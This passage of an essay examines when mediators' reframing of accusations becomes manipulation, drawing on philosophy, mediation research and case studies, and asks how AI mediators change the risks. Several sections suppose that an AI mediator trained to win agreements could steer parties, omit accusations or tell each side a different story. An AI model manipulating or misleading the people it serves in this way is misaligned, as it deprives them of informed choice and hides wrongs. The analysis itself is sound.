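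Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, adds that the design keeps participation private and reduces people to producing and rating opinions. The machine is named after Habermas, but *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an argument by Volpe that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus, and that a system that optimises for it may undermine people's freedom to work things out by talking. According to MINT's summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue in a letter to *Science* that people may trust the machine's statements because they think it is objective, without understanding the choices its designers made about rankings and training.

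The designers have several replies. In 2024 they wrote that a group statement need not express a single view, and that people may endorse one because they think the process was fair. In 2026 they defined common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A statement could therefore include both agreements and disagreements, which would give the next meeting an agenda. The designers also say that the machine's statements are only proposals, which people can criticise and reject. They add that face-to-face discussion benefits only the few who attend, while the decision affects many more people.

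The experiments support each side in part. People's own positions converged, which they did not do when people simply read each other's opinions, so the machine probably found more than a form of words. But the researchers asked participants whether they personally agreed with the statement, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were endorsing a fair process. Training a system to win that kind of agreement gives it little reward for writing "We still disagree about this", although the designers could train it differently.

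The designers also acknowledge that trust and empathy may matter more in resolving a conflict than in agreeing on the text of a document. In the town, all five residents might sign a statement that the shelter should open before winter with a warden on the school route, but the supporter would have signed it without hearing any opponent answer her accusation. If the warden failed to turn up in the first week, the opponents might conclude that the supporter had never cared about their children. If they then asked the council to close the shelter, she would probably feel she had been right about them all along.

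## When reframing becomes manipulation

The supporter might sign a statement that leaves out her accusation because she has decided to let the matter drop, or because the mediator changed the subject every time she raised it until she gave up. The signature looks the same either way, but in the second case the mediator may have manipulated her.

### Hidden influence, faulty reasoning and trickery

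Philosophers don't agree on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes several rival accounts, and under each of them, whether interest reframing counts as manipulation depends on how the mediator does it.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are unaware of and could not easily become aware of. By this definition, a mediator does not manipulate the supporter by telling her, "I'd like to leave their motives aside for now and ask about the date." But it may be manipulation to answer her every remark about motives with a question about dates, because she may not notice that together the questions have changed what the meeting is about.

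The usual objection is that being open about an influence doesn't always make it acceptable. Guilt trips and nagging are manipulative even though everyone can see them. Similarly, if the mediator sighs whenever the supporter mentions the opponents' character, the sigh is manipulative even though the supporter knows what it is for.

Massimo Renzo thinks manipulators deliberately interfere with people's efforts to respond to the reasons they have, so that those people do the wrong thing, or do the right thing for the wrong reason. On his account, it would not be manipulative for a mediator to remind the supporter that each month of argument keeps the warehouse shut, because the delay is a real reason to settle. But distracting her from whether the opponents are sincere would be manipulative, because their sincerity affects whether they will keep to a deal.

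But the supporter has both practical reasons to settle and moral reasons to hold someone to account, and interest reframing draws her towards the practical ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that accounts like Renzo's are hard to assess until they specify which reasons count, and specifying them is most of the problem for a mediator.

Robert Noggle treats manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and attention does if a person dwells on something that matters less to her choice. A mediator could therefore manipulate the supporter without lying, by keeping her attention on opening hours when the accusation matters more to her decision.

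Other philosophers count some kinds of pressure as manipulation too, which would cover some threats to end the mediation.

Many of these definitions require intent. Claudia Mills, for example, thinks manipulators know that the reasons they offer are bad. It is hard to say what a language model knows or intends, but its designers have intentions. If they instruct it to get a settlement and it learns to avoid accusations, the supporter loses the same thing whether or not the model meant to mislead her.

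### Where a restatement becomes a distortion

The supporter said, "You would let people freeze to protect your own comfort." The table pairs honest ways of handling that sentence with distorted ones.

| Honest version | Distorted version | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| To her: "Are you worried about the date as well as their motives?" | To her: "You aren't really angry with them. You're anxious about the date." | She would reject it |
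| To everyone: "She wants the beds open before winter. She also thinks the opponents are putting comfort before lives." | To everyone: "Her concern is the opening date." | It drops the accusation |
| To both sides: "She has accused the opponents of indifference, and they haven't answered yet." | To her: "They've taken your criticism seriously." To them: "She isn't criticising you." | Each side hears a different story |

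A party's rejection of a restatement is strong evidence, but not proof, that the mediator has misreported her. A homeowner who is worried about the price of her house may deny it. The mediator can ask her about it in private but shouldn't present a guess to the other side as her view. Her agreement doesn't prove that a restatement is accurate either, since she may be tired, or prefer the mediator's version because it makes her sound more reasonable than she was.

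*Bridging the Theory-and-Practice Gap* (Gerami, 2009) quotes Bernard Mayer's warning that the deeper a mediator has to dig for a positive goal, the more the result can sound like someone else's view. Parties may then feel patronized or manipulated. "You want to get the beds open" is close to what the supporter said, but if the mediator told her "You both want a caring community," she might reasonably wonder whether the mediator was listening.

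Leaving something out is harder to judge, since a mediator can't repeat everything. A post on the Kluwer Mediation Blog calls it manipulation when mediators summarize the interests but cleverly omit whatever seems unhelpful at that moment. By that standard, the mediator may postpone discussing the accusation but has to say so and come back to it.

Telling the two sides different things isn't always wrong. In private meetings, the mediator might discuss the warden with the opponents and the number of beds with the supporters. One rough test is to imagine both sides reading the two conversations side by side. It's fine if they find that the mediator discussed different subjects, but they shouldn't find different accounts of what the supporter said.

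### What human mediators admit

Human mediators don't reliably meet these standards. James Coben, a law professor and mediator, wrote in 2000 that mediators "routinely and unabashedly" manipulate and deceive people to get settlements. *Mediation Manipulation* (2019), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, includes his article among the readings for an ethics event.

Several of Coben's examples involve reframing. An employee demands that the company fire an alleged harasser, and the mediator restates this as a wish for "consequences for unacceptable workplace behavior". A written warning would satisfy the new version but not the original. Other mediators exaggerate progress early to keep people talking, then warn of stalemate when a settlement is close. At a training event, Coben was stunned by how many mediators thought encouraging parties to skip lunch was a good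 tactic. He wrote from experience and did not measure how common these practices were.

Gerami quotes mediators whom Colleen Hanycz interviewed about Ontario's mandatory mediation programme. One thought that pushing people towards settlement was an abuse of the role, but admitted that pushing harder would settle far more cases. Another said that parties sometimes have no idea what is good for them, and that the only thing good for them is settlement. The second mediator would presumably feel justified in steering the supporter away from her accusation.

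Private meetings make this easier. According to Gerami, a mediator can carry ideas from one room to the other and present them as the mediator's own, so neither side knows where they came from. Coben (2015), in *Barnacles, Aristocracy and Truth Denial*, complains that in lawsuits the parties are "literally locked away from one another", despite mediation's promise of self-determination.

*Trick or Treat* (Coben and Love, 2010) offers two questions for telling helpful moves from manipulative ones. Does the move help a party understand what is at stake, what the other side is saying and the options? Is it consistent with the integrity of the mediator and the process, so that a party who found out about it later wouldn't feel tricked?

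Some reframing is easy to accept. Coben and Love accept replacing "custody" and "visitation" with "parenting arrangements", as long as the mediator uses such techniques with both sides. They also approve of what the mediator Margaret Shaw did in a commercial dispute. During a break, the plaintiff told her that he was struggling to pay his mortgage. When the talks stalled, she reminded him that the money on offer would pay it off. She connected the offer to a need he had described, and he could judge for himself whether it mattered.

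The harassment example fails the first question if the employer never learns that the employee wants the person fired. Similarly, if the supporter's opponents hear only about her timetable, they understand less of what she is saying than they did before the mediator spoke.

Coben and Love also worry that people with experience of mediation can often recognise these techniques and discount them, while someone at her first mediation can't. In the town, the council's lawyer might see through a reframing that the supporter takes at face value. Coben and Love recommend that mediators explain the technique, and doubt that this makes it less effective. For example, people tend to undervalue an offer because it comes from an opponent. A mediator could get round this by pretending to have thought of the offer, but could also just ask, "Would you see this differently if I had suggested it?"

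### What the professional rules require

Under the *Model Standards* of the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, self-determination requires "free and informed choices". An opponent who settles because he wrongly believes the supporter has withdrawn her accusation has not made a fully informed choice. The standards also require mediators to withdraw if they can't stay impartial, and strongly advise them against fees that depend on the result. Such fees can give mediators a stake in settling. Training an AI mediator to maximise settlements, or paying its supplier for each one, would create a similar incentive.

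The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 518* (2025) holds lawyers to a stricter standard of honesty when they mediate than when they negotiate for a client. A negotiator may bluff to some extent about what the client will accept, because people expect opponents to exaggerate. A mediator may not, because people trust a neutral and have less reason to be on guard. A mediator must not falsely call something the other side's best offer, or tell a party that a settlement is in its best interest. The mediator must also avoid "any inappropriate gloss" when describing one side's position to the other, but may pass on a party's statement if it is clear whose it is.

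This changed the American Bar Association's 2006 view that the rule against dishonesty should not hold lawyers to a higher standard when they mediate than when they represent clients. JAMS's *Truth, Confidentiality and the Case for Mediation* describes the new opinion as persuasive guidance rather than binding law. The opinion applies only to lawyers, and it leaves "inappropriate gloss" largely undefined, since its example is the false claim about a best offer. Whether "She wants the beds open before winter" is an inappropriate gloss on "You would let people freeze" remains a matter of judgment.

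But the reasoning about trust also applies to AI mediators. Residents who would automatically discount what the council says about the opponents may not discount a summary from a system the council introduces as neutral.

### Every summary frames the dispute

A mediator could reply that any summary of a quarrel frames it, because the summarizer has to choose what to put first and what to leave out. Gerami adds that mediators start judging as soon as they hear the parties' accounts, so they can't be completely neutral even if they try.

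The same argument comes up in medicine. Patients seem more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive than if they hear that 10% die. The surgeon has to use one wording or the other, so some people conclude that choosing the more effective one can't be manipulative.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with an example in which Jones, on his way to a job interview, can't help bumping into other passengers on a crowded subway. He notices a rival for the job standing near the door and bumps him off the train just as the door closes. Jones couldn't avoid bumping into some passengers, but that doesn't excuse pushing his rival out.

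The story shows that a mediator can't justify a particular frame just by saying that some frame was unavoidable. Choosing a frame deliberately is still better than choosing one at random, but whether the choice is acceptable depends on its purpose. A mediator who mentions the timetable first because the supporter did so is helping the opponents understand her, while one who mentions only the timetable because it will produce a deal is acting more like Jones.

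The surgeon can also give both figures, and the mediator can likewise state both the interest and the accusation, then ask the supporter which she wants to discuss first. The order will still have some influence, so this reduces the problem without removing it.

A more troubling reply is that some manipulation may be worth it, such as hiding an insult to get forty people indoors before the first frost. *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* suggests that, if welfare is what matters, the norm against manipulation is a rule of thumb that usually works but can go badly wrong when the manipulator is well informed and cares about the person. To be that well informed, the mediator would have to know whether the accusation is true, whether the supporter would rather have an answer than an early opening, and how both sides would react if they discovered the manipulation. A mediator is unlikely to know any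 of this after two public meetings.

### What changes when the mediator is an AI

Some AI mediators are already designed to steer people. Li and colleagues use the word "steering" for half of their Reddit mediator's job, guiding people "toward resolution". Human mediators steer too, and AI mediators differ from them more in scale, access to private information and the way people respond to machines.

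A human mediator's bad habits affect only that mediator's clients. Bergen and Kraus note that an automated mediator can talk privately with every negotiator at once, and the same model could do so in hundreds of towns. If it habitually recasts accusations as scheduling problems, nobody in one town will see the pattern.

Researchers could test an AI mediator for bias by giving it the same insult a thousand times, attributing it to a supporter half the time and to an opponent the other half, and comparing the restatements. Nobody can do that with a human mediator, so an AI's bias may be easier to measure as well as more widespread.

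Reframing can be biased by showing one side more respect than the other. Hale and Gratch warn that language models absorb biases from the human text they learn from, possibly including a Western outlook, and that this could stop them from being neutral. In the town, a model might write, "The supporters believe the town has a duty to homeless people. The opponents feel anxious about the school." Both sentences could be accurate, but it is unfair to present one side's view as a principle and the other's as a feeling, whichever side is given the principle.

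#### Knowing both sides' secrets

An AI that has interviewed everyone may know both sides' priorities. The *Model Standards* forbid mediators to reveal what someone said in a private session, even indirectly, without that person's consent. But even a good proposal can reveal such information. If the AI suggests forty beds in a building a mile away, the supporters may work out that the opponents care more about the distance than about the number of beds, and ask for fifty.

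Human mediators face the same difficulty, but an AI could use exact figures from dozens of interviews. It should ask before using them: "May I suggest packages based on what you've told me? The other side may be able to guess your priorities from what I propose."

One mediator whom Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed described talks that stalled after an AI suggested a settlement figure, because the number became an anchor. Another liked the idea of an AI telling parties their odds of doing better elsewhere, because her role kept her from telling them they were overestimating their chances. That could be useful if the odds are sound, but it would also let a mediator use an AI that the parties may think is neutral to apply pressure that she isn't allowed to apply herself.

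It may also be unclear whom the AI works for. Garcia Ayala and colleagues list the lead mediator, a co-mediator, the parties, the host institution and the paying client as those whose values it might have to put first. If the council pays for the system and wants the shelter open by November, the opponents are entitled to know that.

#### Borrowed words and changed minds

People can also pick up the mediator's vocabulary. After reading three summaries that mention her "timetable concerns", the supporter may start using the phrase herself. It would then be hard to tell whether she had reconsidered or was just going along with the system. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues likewise say that people whose opinions shift after talking to an AI may simply be deferring to something that sounds authoritative.

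An AI can affect opinions without arguing for anything. In the 2026 experiment on self-reflection before group discussions, some people prepared by talking to an AI instructed to stay neutral, while others watched an unrelated video. Talking to the AI led more people to change their rating of a policy during preparation. Some of them may have changed their minds for good reasons, since the AI helped them examine their assumptions. But the Kroc Institute cites research in which political conversations with AI hardened people's views, even though the models never took a side.

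Developers can make AI models more persuasive when they try to. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changes to their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

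Those models were arguing for political positions, which a mediator shouldn't do. Still, the result is a warning for anyone who trains an AI mediator to get agreements, because the mediator may be rewarded more for saying "She isn't criticising you" than for telling the truth.

### What laws and developers' rules cover

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems, but its threshold is high. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. The decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The ban applies even if nobody intended the system to have this effect.

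An AI that left the supporter's accusation out of a summary would probably not meet that test, but one that deceived an abused woman into agreeing to keep living with her abuser might. *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* says manipulation has "so many shades" that the law rarely polices it as such. A narrow ban is therefore understandable, but it leaves most bad reframing to professional and technical rules.

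Guidance for human mediators who use AI is more practical. Virginia Courts' *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technology*, dated July 2026, tells mediators to disclose the technology and its purpose, get everyone's informed consent, and let parties opt out. It also tells mediators not to assume the technology's output is neutral and to avoid tools that give one party an advantage. The guide does not discuss how an AI should restate what someone said.

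AI developers' own rules come closer to addressing that question. According to the Kroc Institute, Anthropic's 2026 constitution says its Claude models should be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". "Her concern is the opening date" is a fair example of dishonest diplomacy. In the 2025 versions of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI told models not to pursue their own agenda by steering users, and counted selective emphasis and omitting viewpoints as possible forms of steering.

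These documents describe how the developers want their models to behave, so they are not evidence that the models behave that way. They also can't settle every case. For example, a company that builds a mediation service can legitimately tell a model to help people reach agreement, and the model then has to decide how much emphasis on common ground is too much.

### Safeguards, and which of them anyone has tested

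The simplest safeguard is to disclose the aim. An AI mediator could begin by saying, "I'm going to look for things you could trade. That means spending less time on who is to blame. Is that the right place to start?" The supporter would then know why the conversation keeps returning to dates.

There is little evidence on whether reframing still works when people know what the mediator is trying to achieve. A bot that added missing arguments to discussions of healthcare was useful even when people knew it was an AI, but knowing that is different from knowing its aim. Coben and Love argue that openness needn't weaken a mediator's techniques, but they did not test this.

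A mediator can also ask each party to confirm or correct the restatement before anyone else sees it. Five of the 21 mediators interviewed by Garcia Ayala and colleagues described a similar practice called *looping*, in which they reflect back and summarize what a person has said. The best evidence for correction comes from the Habermas Machine, where most participants preferred the statement revised after their critiques to the original. But the researchers measured only which statement people liked, and people can like a softened statement that is misleading.

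The supporter is probably more likely to look for the missing accusation if the mediator asks "What have I left out?" than if it asks "Is that right?", which is easy to answer with a polite yes. To test this, researchers could have an AI mediator deliberately omit each person's main complaint from its summary, then count how many people object after each question. They would correct the summaries before the other side saw them.

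Keeping the supporter's original sentence on her screen beside the AI's version would make omissions easier to spot. Showing the original to the opponents is riskier, because they would read the insult that the restatement was meant to spare them. One compromise is to let her decide whether they see it, and to label the restatement as the mediator's wording either way. The label would fit the American Bar Association's requirement that lawyer-mediators make clear whose statement they are passing on. None of the AI mediation experiments described here compared showing both sides the original with hiding it.

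Finally, people should be able to refuse. The writers in the gun-law chats turned down about a third of the AI's suggestions, so people do refuse when they can do so without consequence. Refusing an AI mediator altogether is harder. If the council offers no human alternative, or treats anyone who declines as an obstacle to the shelter, the supporter may accept a description of her complaint that she would have rejected if she had felt free to.

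## When one party is in the wrong

Leaving out the supporter's accusation is unfair to her but puts nobody in danger. In other disputes, leaving out an accusation could. *Mediating Value Conflicts* (Illes, Ellemers and Harinck, 2014) describes a man who complained that his neighbours, a married couple, were noisy late into the night and ignored his requests to be quiet. By listening to both sides, the mediator learned that he was reporting domestic violence. He wanted justice for the wife, but she preferred him to stay out of it, and her husband did not want to take part in mediation.

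A mediator who treated this as a conflict of interest would probably have suggested quiet hours. The couple might have agreed to keep the noise down after ten, and the neighbour to text instead of knocking. He would have slept better, and the mediator could have recorded a success. But the agreement would not have addressed the violence and might have made it harder to stop. The husband would have had a new reason to keep his wife silent, and the neighbour would no longer have had a reason to come to the door. The agreement would also have treated the couple as one party, although the wife may have needed protection from her husband.

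Illes and colleagues call this a classic value conflict, because the neighbour's culture strongly condemned violence against women and the couple's treated it as more commonplace. That explains why the two men might have argued. But if the husband was hitting his wife, he was wronging her regardless of either culture's norms. Inviting both men to explain their views on marriage would have hidden that wrong as thoroughly as setting quiet hours.

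### How mediation can bury a wrong

Cobb (1997), in *The Domestication of Violence in Mediation*, found that accusations of violence usually disappear during mediation. She analysed 30 community mediation sessions taped in New England in 1990, most of them court-referred. Someone told a story of violence in 22 sessions, and in 18 of those a claim about rights turned into talk about needs, a change Cobb calls *domestication*.

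On her account, a rights claim connects the speaker to other people through a moral rule they must all obey, whereas a need connects other people's behaviour only to the speaker's state of mind. A wife who tells her husband "You had no right to hit me" is appealing to a rule that binds him however she feels about it. If she says "I need to feel safe" instead, she is asking for something he could provide and inviting him to say what he needs in return, as if attacker and victim were two people with a shared problem.

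In one session, a 15-year-old girl asked for an equal say in the rules about her own life, such as her bedtime of 8.30 on school nights. She complained that she had no rights, and compared her adoptive parents with the biological parents who had hit her. Her father reinterpreted this as a request for "fuller participation", and her mother talked about privileges and responsibilities. A mediator then told her, "Everything is bargain." Cobb points out that nobody mentioned the parents' responsibilities.

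The example also shows how broadly Cobb defines violence. Her list includes rape and beatings, but also loud music and thrown pizza, so her figures don't show that mediators suppressed 18 serious assaults. She didn't compare the sessions with court hearings or ask the disputants what mediation meant to them, and she acknowledged that mediators' training had probably improved since 1990. But she found no relationship between how severe the violence was and whether the story of it remained part of the mediation. A restraining order was in force during eight of the 18 sessions, and in seven of those the agreement didn't address it.

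The four exceptions may be more useful to a mediator. A ten-year-old who had shoved a school bus driver agreed to stop riding her bus. A man who had assaulted a doctor agreed to apologize and pay the medical bills. A group of teenagers apologized to a property owner and listened to a lecture about respect. Only the fourth case, between a father and his daughter's boyfriend, ended without an agreement. So people can settle a dispute and still be clear about who wronged whom. But in all three settlements, the wrongdoers faced criminal charges if they refused. People using an AI mediator in a chat window will rarely face that kind of pressure.

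Trina Grillo, a law professor and mediator, was concerned with what mediation does to the weaker party, especially when a court requires it. In *The Mediation Alternative* (1991), she argued that mediators' discomfort with anger and blame can harm women in custody disputes. If the mediator insists on talking about the future, a mother can't explain why she doesn't trust the father with their children, and she looks unreasonable if she persists. An AI mediator that responds to rising hostility with calming messages could make the same mistake by treating a party's anger as the problem, whether or not it is justified.

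The privacy of mediation can add to the harm. StopVAW, a website about violence against women, warns that mediation keeps abuse hidden from public scrutiny. The site describes this as especially damaging in countries just beginning to introduce protection orders, where mediation can replace the accountability the new laws were meant to bring.

The anthropologist Laura Nader extended the criticism to whole societies. In *Controlling Processes* (Nader, 1997), she treats persuading people to want harmony instead of justice as a form of control. In *The Underside of Conflict Management* (Nader, 2001), she argues that the movement for alternatives to court rests on a model of law that denies that power is unequal and ignores social justice. In the town, the council could call anyone who keeps asking about the consultation "not constructive" and never answer the question.

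Davidheiser replies in *Harmony, Peacemaking, and Power*, with evidence from The Gambia, that people can use mediation to challenge hierarchies as well as to reinforce them. The shelter talks could do either. A parent who would never otherwise get a private meeting with the council leader might get one through a mediator. But mediation might also replace the public hearing at which she could have embarrassed him.

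### Settlements that leave rights undeclared

Even a polite settlement can leave an injustice in place. Fiss (1984), in *Against Settlement*, compares settling a lawsuit with plea bargaining, because both save the courts time but "justice may not be done". He objects to picturing a lawsuit as a quarrel between two neighbours, because this assumes that the parties are roughly equal. He argues that many lawsuits are more like a member of a racial minority suing a police department for brutality.

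Fiss gives three reasons why a poorer party may settle for too little. It may be unable to afford the information it needs to predict what a court would award, it may need the money immediately, or it may be unable to pay for a trial. The richer side can anticipate the cost of that trial and reduce its offer accordingly, so a poor plaintiff who settles to avoid the cost of litigation still bears it. A judge can lessen the effect of such inequalities, for example by asking questions or calling extra witnesses, whereas bargaining leaves them in place.

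Fiss also thinks that courts exist to interpret and enforce public values, not just to end quarrels. Suppose the law required the council to consult residents before it chose a site, and the council now offers the opponents a warden if they drop their legal challenge. The opponents might be delighted with the deal, but no court would have decided whether the council broke the law, and residents near its next project would have to argue the same question again.

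It is also hard to know who can consent for a group. Fiss notes that even a company's chief executive may settle a lawsuit to avoid embarrassing disclosures that the shareholders would want to see. The shelter's opponents have no constitution or elected leader, so a parent who signs for them may be speaking for only six people. The people who would sleep in the shelter may not be represented at all.

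Peacebuilders have a similar worry. *Orienting AI Toward Peace* (Stray, 2023) quotes John Paul Lederach on people who distrusted conflict "resolution". They feared it would get rid of a conflict while they were raising important and legitimate issues. In their experience, quick solutions to deep problems produced good words but no real change. Lederach's alternative, *conflict transformation*, aims to change the conditions that produced the conflict. If the council has ignored residents for years, a warden would not be enough, and the council would have to change how it makes decisions.

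### Rotten compromises and legitimate opponents

The philosopher Avishai Margalit generally favours compromise, and accepts that peace can be worth some loss of justice. But in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010) he argues that people must never agree to establish or maintain an inhuman regime, meaning one of cruelty and humiliation. One of his examples of such an agreement is the 1938 Munich agreement with Hitler.

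By that standard, hardly any compromise a community mediator handles is rotten, and the shelter's supporters couldn't cite Margalit as a reason to refuse to discuss a warden. His argument is about political regimes, but his point that an agreement's benefits don't excuse everything in it also applies to smaller disputes. If a deal in the noise dispute let the neighbour sleep but required the wife to go on living with a violent husband, the benefit to the neighbour would not make it acceptable.

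The political theorist Chantal Mouffe gives a different reason to stop calling opponents evil. She thinks conflict is a permanent part of democracy, and that the task is to turn enemies into adversaries. People want to destroy an enemy, but they accept an adversary's right to defend a position they oppose. She worries that when politics becomes a struggle between good and evil, people see no point in debating someone they regard as evil.

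Like interest reframing, this moves a conversation away from evil. But Mouffe criticizes theories that reduce politics to bargaining between interests, because they neglect people's passions and shared identities. If the supporter came to see her opponents as adversaries, she could still insist, angrily, that the town has a duty to shelter people, and she wouldn't have to trade anything. She would, however, stop claiming that anyone who disagrees has no place in the debate. That is more than a change of tone, since a polite person may still want to silence her opponents.

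Mouffe's idea also has limits. The adversaries she describes share a commitment to liberty and equality, although they disagree about what these require. A man who beats his wife is not her adversary in a legitimate debate about marriage. Adversaries can also lie, so somebody would still have to find out when the council chose the warehouse, even if the opponents accepted the council as a worthy rival.

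### In defence of mediation

A mediator can describe what two people want without implying that their wants are equally good. The mediator may need to know that a violent husband is afraid of losing his home, if only to predict what he will do. Talk of needs doesn't always remove the moral claim, either. Cobb acknowledges that if a woman says, "I need for you to stop hitting me," the sentence may work like a claim of right, depending on how the others respond. If the mediator replies, "So safety matters to you. And what matters to him?", her safety becomes one item on a list. The mediator could instead keep her safety out of the bargaining by replying, "The hitting has to stop, whatever else we discuss."

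People may also want a deal more than a verdict. One divorce mediator told Garcia Ayala and colleagues about clients who knowingly give up legal advantages to leave an abusive marriage sooner. She described their reasoning as "It's worth it to me to get the hell out of here." Three other mediators in the study also accept cases of domestic violence or sexual harassment if they believe mediation may help the victim.

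Slate's *Breaking Up Is Hard Enough To Do* (2010) argues that barring abuse victims from court mediation probably hurts them, if mediators screen for violence, watch for power imbalances and use separate rooms when necessary. A decade after her divorce, one victim told the author that nothing she had ever been through was worse than the cross-examination.

These are good reasons to let victims choose mediation, but they don't show that the resulting settlements are just. A woman's preference for a quick deal depends partly on how slow and painful the alternative is, and her husband can exploit her eagerness to leave. One mediator in the study by Garcia Ayala and colleagues recalled a husband who "wanted the wife on the street". The mediator worked on persuading him until the couple reached an agreement the mediator considered fair.

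Finally, the person making an accusation may be mistaken. The experiments on American partisans, Israelis and Palestinians found that people tend to see more hatred in the other side than in their own. But that research concerned the motives of large groups, so it gives a mediator some reason to doubt "They don't care if people freeze" but very little reason to doubt "He hit me", which reports an event. A mediator also can't assume that all is well because nobody has complained. Another mediator thought a 30-minute session had gone well until the husband wrote to say that his wife was verbally abusive and that they couldn't continue together.

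### Equal voice, equal accuracy and equal conduct

False equivalence means treating two parties' conduct or claims as equal when they aren't. People can easily confuse it with giving both parties a hearing, which is usually right. The table separates three things a mediator might treat as equal.

| What the mediator treats as equal | When this is justified | How it could go wrong at the shelter meeting |
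|---|---|---|
| Voice: each side's chance to speak and be understood | Almost always, though not always in the same room | The chair cuts off the opponents because the supporters find them offensive |
| Accuracy: how well the evidence supports each side's claims | Only if the evidence is evenly balanced | "Opinions differ on when the council chose the site," although the minutes give the date |
| Moral standing: how defensible each side's conduct is | Only if the conduct is comparable | "Both sides have said hurtful things," when one side shouted and the other invented a crime |

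A mediator can give both sides an equal voice without treating their claims or conduct as equal. Cobb analyses an opening speech in which the mediator promises each party a turn and tells them that they have the power to resolve the problem themselves. She argues that this already makes them jointly responsible for resolving it. A mediator could avoid implying equal blame by adding, "You will each have time to speak. That doesn't mean I think you are equally responsible for what happened."

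Being right about one fact also doesn't make someone right about everything else. If the minutes show that the council chose the warehouse before it consulted anyone, the opponents were right about the timing, but they could still be wrong about what the town owes to people without homes.

### When to state a fact, name a wrong, stop or refer

*When the evidence settles a fact that one side denies, the mediator should state that fact.* For example, it could say, "The minutes show that the council chose the site on 3 March and opened the consultation on 20 April." It should not add that the consultation was a sham, because the dates alone can't prove that. If the evidence doesn't settle the question, the mediator should explain what is missing and who could find it, rather than call it a difference of perspective.

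Telling a party that they did wrong is riskier. Garcia Ayala and colleagues describe a mediation between Central American and Armenian students who had been fighting at school. A junior mediator who shared a background with the Central American students chatted with them in Spanish slang, then started telling students that they had done wrong. The Armenian students withdrew, and the mediation stalled. The mediator may have been right, but he had already seemed to favour one group.

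A mediator needs more than personal disapproval to call one party's conduct wrong. The basis could be an admission, a finding by a court or inquiry, or a rule that everyone accepted at the start. If a resident breaks an agreed rule by threatening the supporter during the meeting, the mediator should call it a threat. If the wrong happened earlier and the facts are clear, it is often better for the person who suffered it to describe it, and for the mediator to make sure that description stays in the agreement. The doctor in Cobb's study demanded an apology himself. Cobb reports that in the four exceptional cases, the victims' stories survived even though both the mediators and the accused tried to reformulate them, so mediators may need to watch for this habit in themselves.

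*If violence or coercion means that someone can't safely refuse a deal, the mediator should stop the negotiation.* To judge this, the mediator can ask what would happen if that person refused. Losing some money is an ordinary result of failing to settle, but a beating is not. Mediation Magazine's *Safe Haven*, from the American Arbitration Association, calls for mediators to assess whether mediation is appropriate and for special procedures in domestic disputes. The mediator should also avoid announcing in front of both spouses that the session is over because of abuse, since that would tell the husband that his wife, or the neighbour, had talked.

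In the noise dispute, the mediator could end the session for some neutral reason, arrange to speak to the wife alone and tell her where she can get help. The mediator should give weight to her wish to keep the neighbour out of it, because she may know better than the neighbour does what would provoke her husband. Her wish might also come from fear, so the mediator shouldn't take it as proof that she is safe. If she is in immediate danger, someone should call the emergency services. The mediator can return to the neighbour's request for quiet hours later, if he still wants them.

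A mediator doesn't always have to stop when one side has far more power than the other. Suppose a council has lawyers and can wait for years, while its opponents are organized only through a group chat. Free legal advice and a few extra weeks might be enough for the opponents to bargain properly. If the weaker side still has no realistic way to refuse a deal, the mediator should refer the case to someone with the power to protect that side.

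*A claim of right needs a referral when the parties can't settle it fairly between themselves.* People are free to give up many legal claims, as long as they know what they are giving up. A resident who says "The consultation was illegal" should hear from a lawyer before trading that claim for a warden. The case for going to court is stronger when the ruling would affect people who aren't in the mediation, as Fiss's argument implies. If the shelter's rules excluded people who use wheelchairs, for instance, the supporters and opponents would have no authority to bargain away those people's claim.

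### What an AI mediator can detect

Domestic violence is probably the most important thing for an AI mediator to detect, and one of the hardest. Garcia Ayala and colleagues imagined, but didn't build, an AI that would interview each party in private, analyse their words, tone of voice, facial expressions and hesitations, and warn the mediator about abuse. They note that existing screening tools for violence between partners can miss as many as 70% of cases.

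The AI might also classify an abuser as cooperative and his victim as unstable, because an experienced abuser may seem calm and reasonable while a traumatized victim seems confused or hostile. But ending every mediation that shows signs of abuse would also do harm, by blocking the quick exit that some victims want. And an AI that communicates only by text can't tell who is sitting beside the person typing.

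Garcia Ayala and colleagues suggest a narrower role, in which a human mediator asks the AI to point out passages that are evidence for or against coercion. The mediator could then check them and decide what to do. This is also untested, but at least a mistake by the AI wouldn't automatically end the session or mark it as safe.

An AI can detect some inequality by asking who has a lawyer, who pays the bills and what each person would do without a deal, but it is much harder to check whether the answers are honest. The company that supplies the AI may also have little reason to look closely. Garcia Ayala and colleagues warn that if customers pay for each agreement, the AI may come to favour whoever is best placed to decide quickly, which in the town would be the council.

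Claims of right are easier to detect when people use words such as "illegal" or "entitled", but people can make such claims without those words, as in "I need for you to stop hitting me". They may also use the language of rights for more minor complaints, such as saying "I have a right to some peace" about a barking dog. An AI would therefore have to consider what the speaker is asking for and what would happen if the other side refused.

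AI mediators should do best when one party denies a fact, as long as they have the relevant documents. Current language models can easily compare a councillor's claim with a set of minutes. One mediator in the interview study thought that AI could replace judges but not mediators, because weighing a large body of evidence is easier for a machine than building trust. But after finding the right date, the AI also has to be willing to state it to an angry councillor.

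There is little direct evidence on whether AI mediators would do this. In the jersey experiment, neither the buyer nor the seller was clearly at fault, so the AI had no wrong to name. Stray and colleagues tested balanced political answers, and people on both sides fairly often approved of them. But on a factual question, such as when the council chose the site, a reminder that reasonable people disagree would be a false equivalence.

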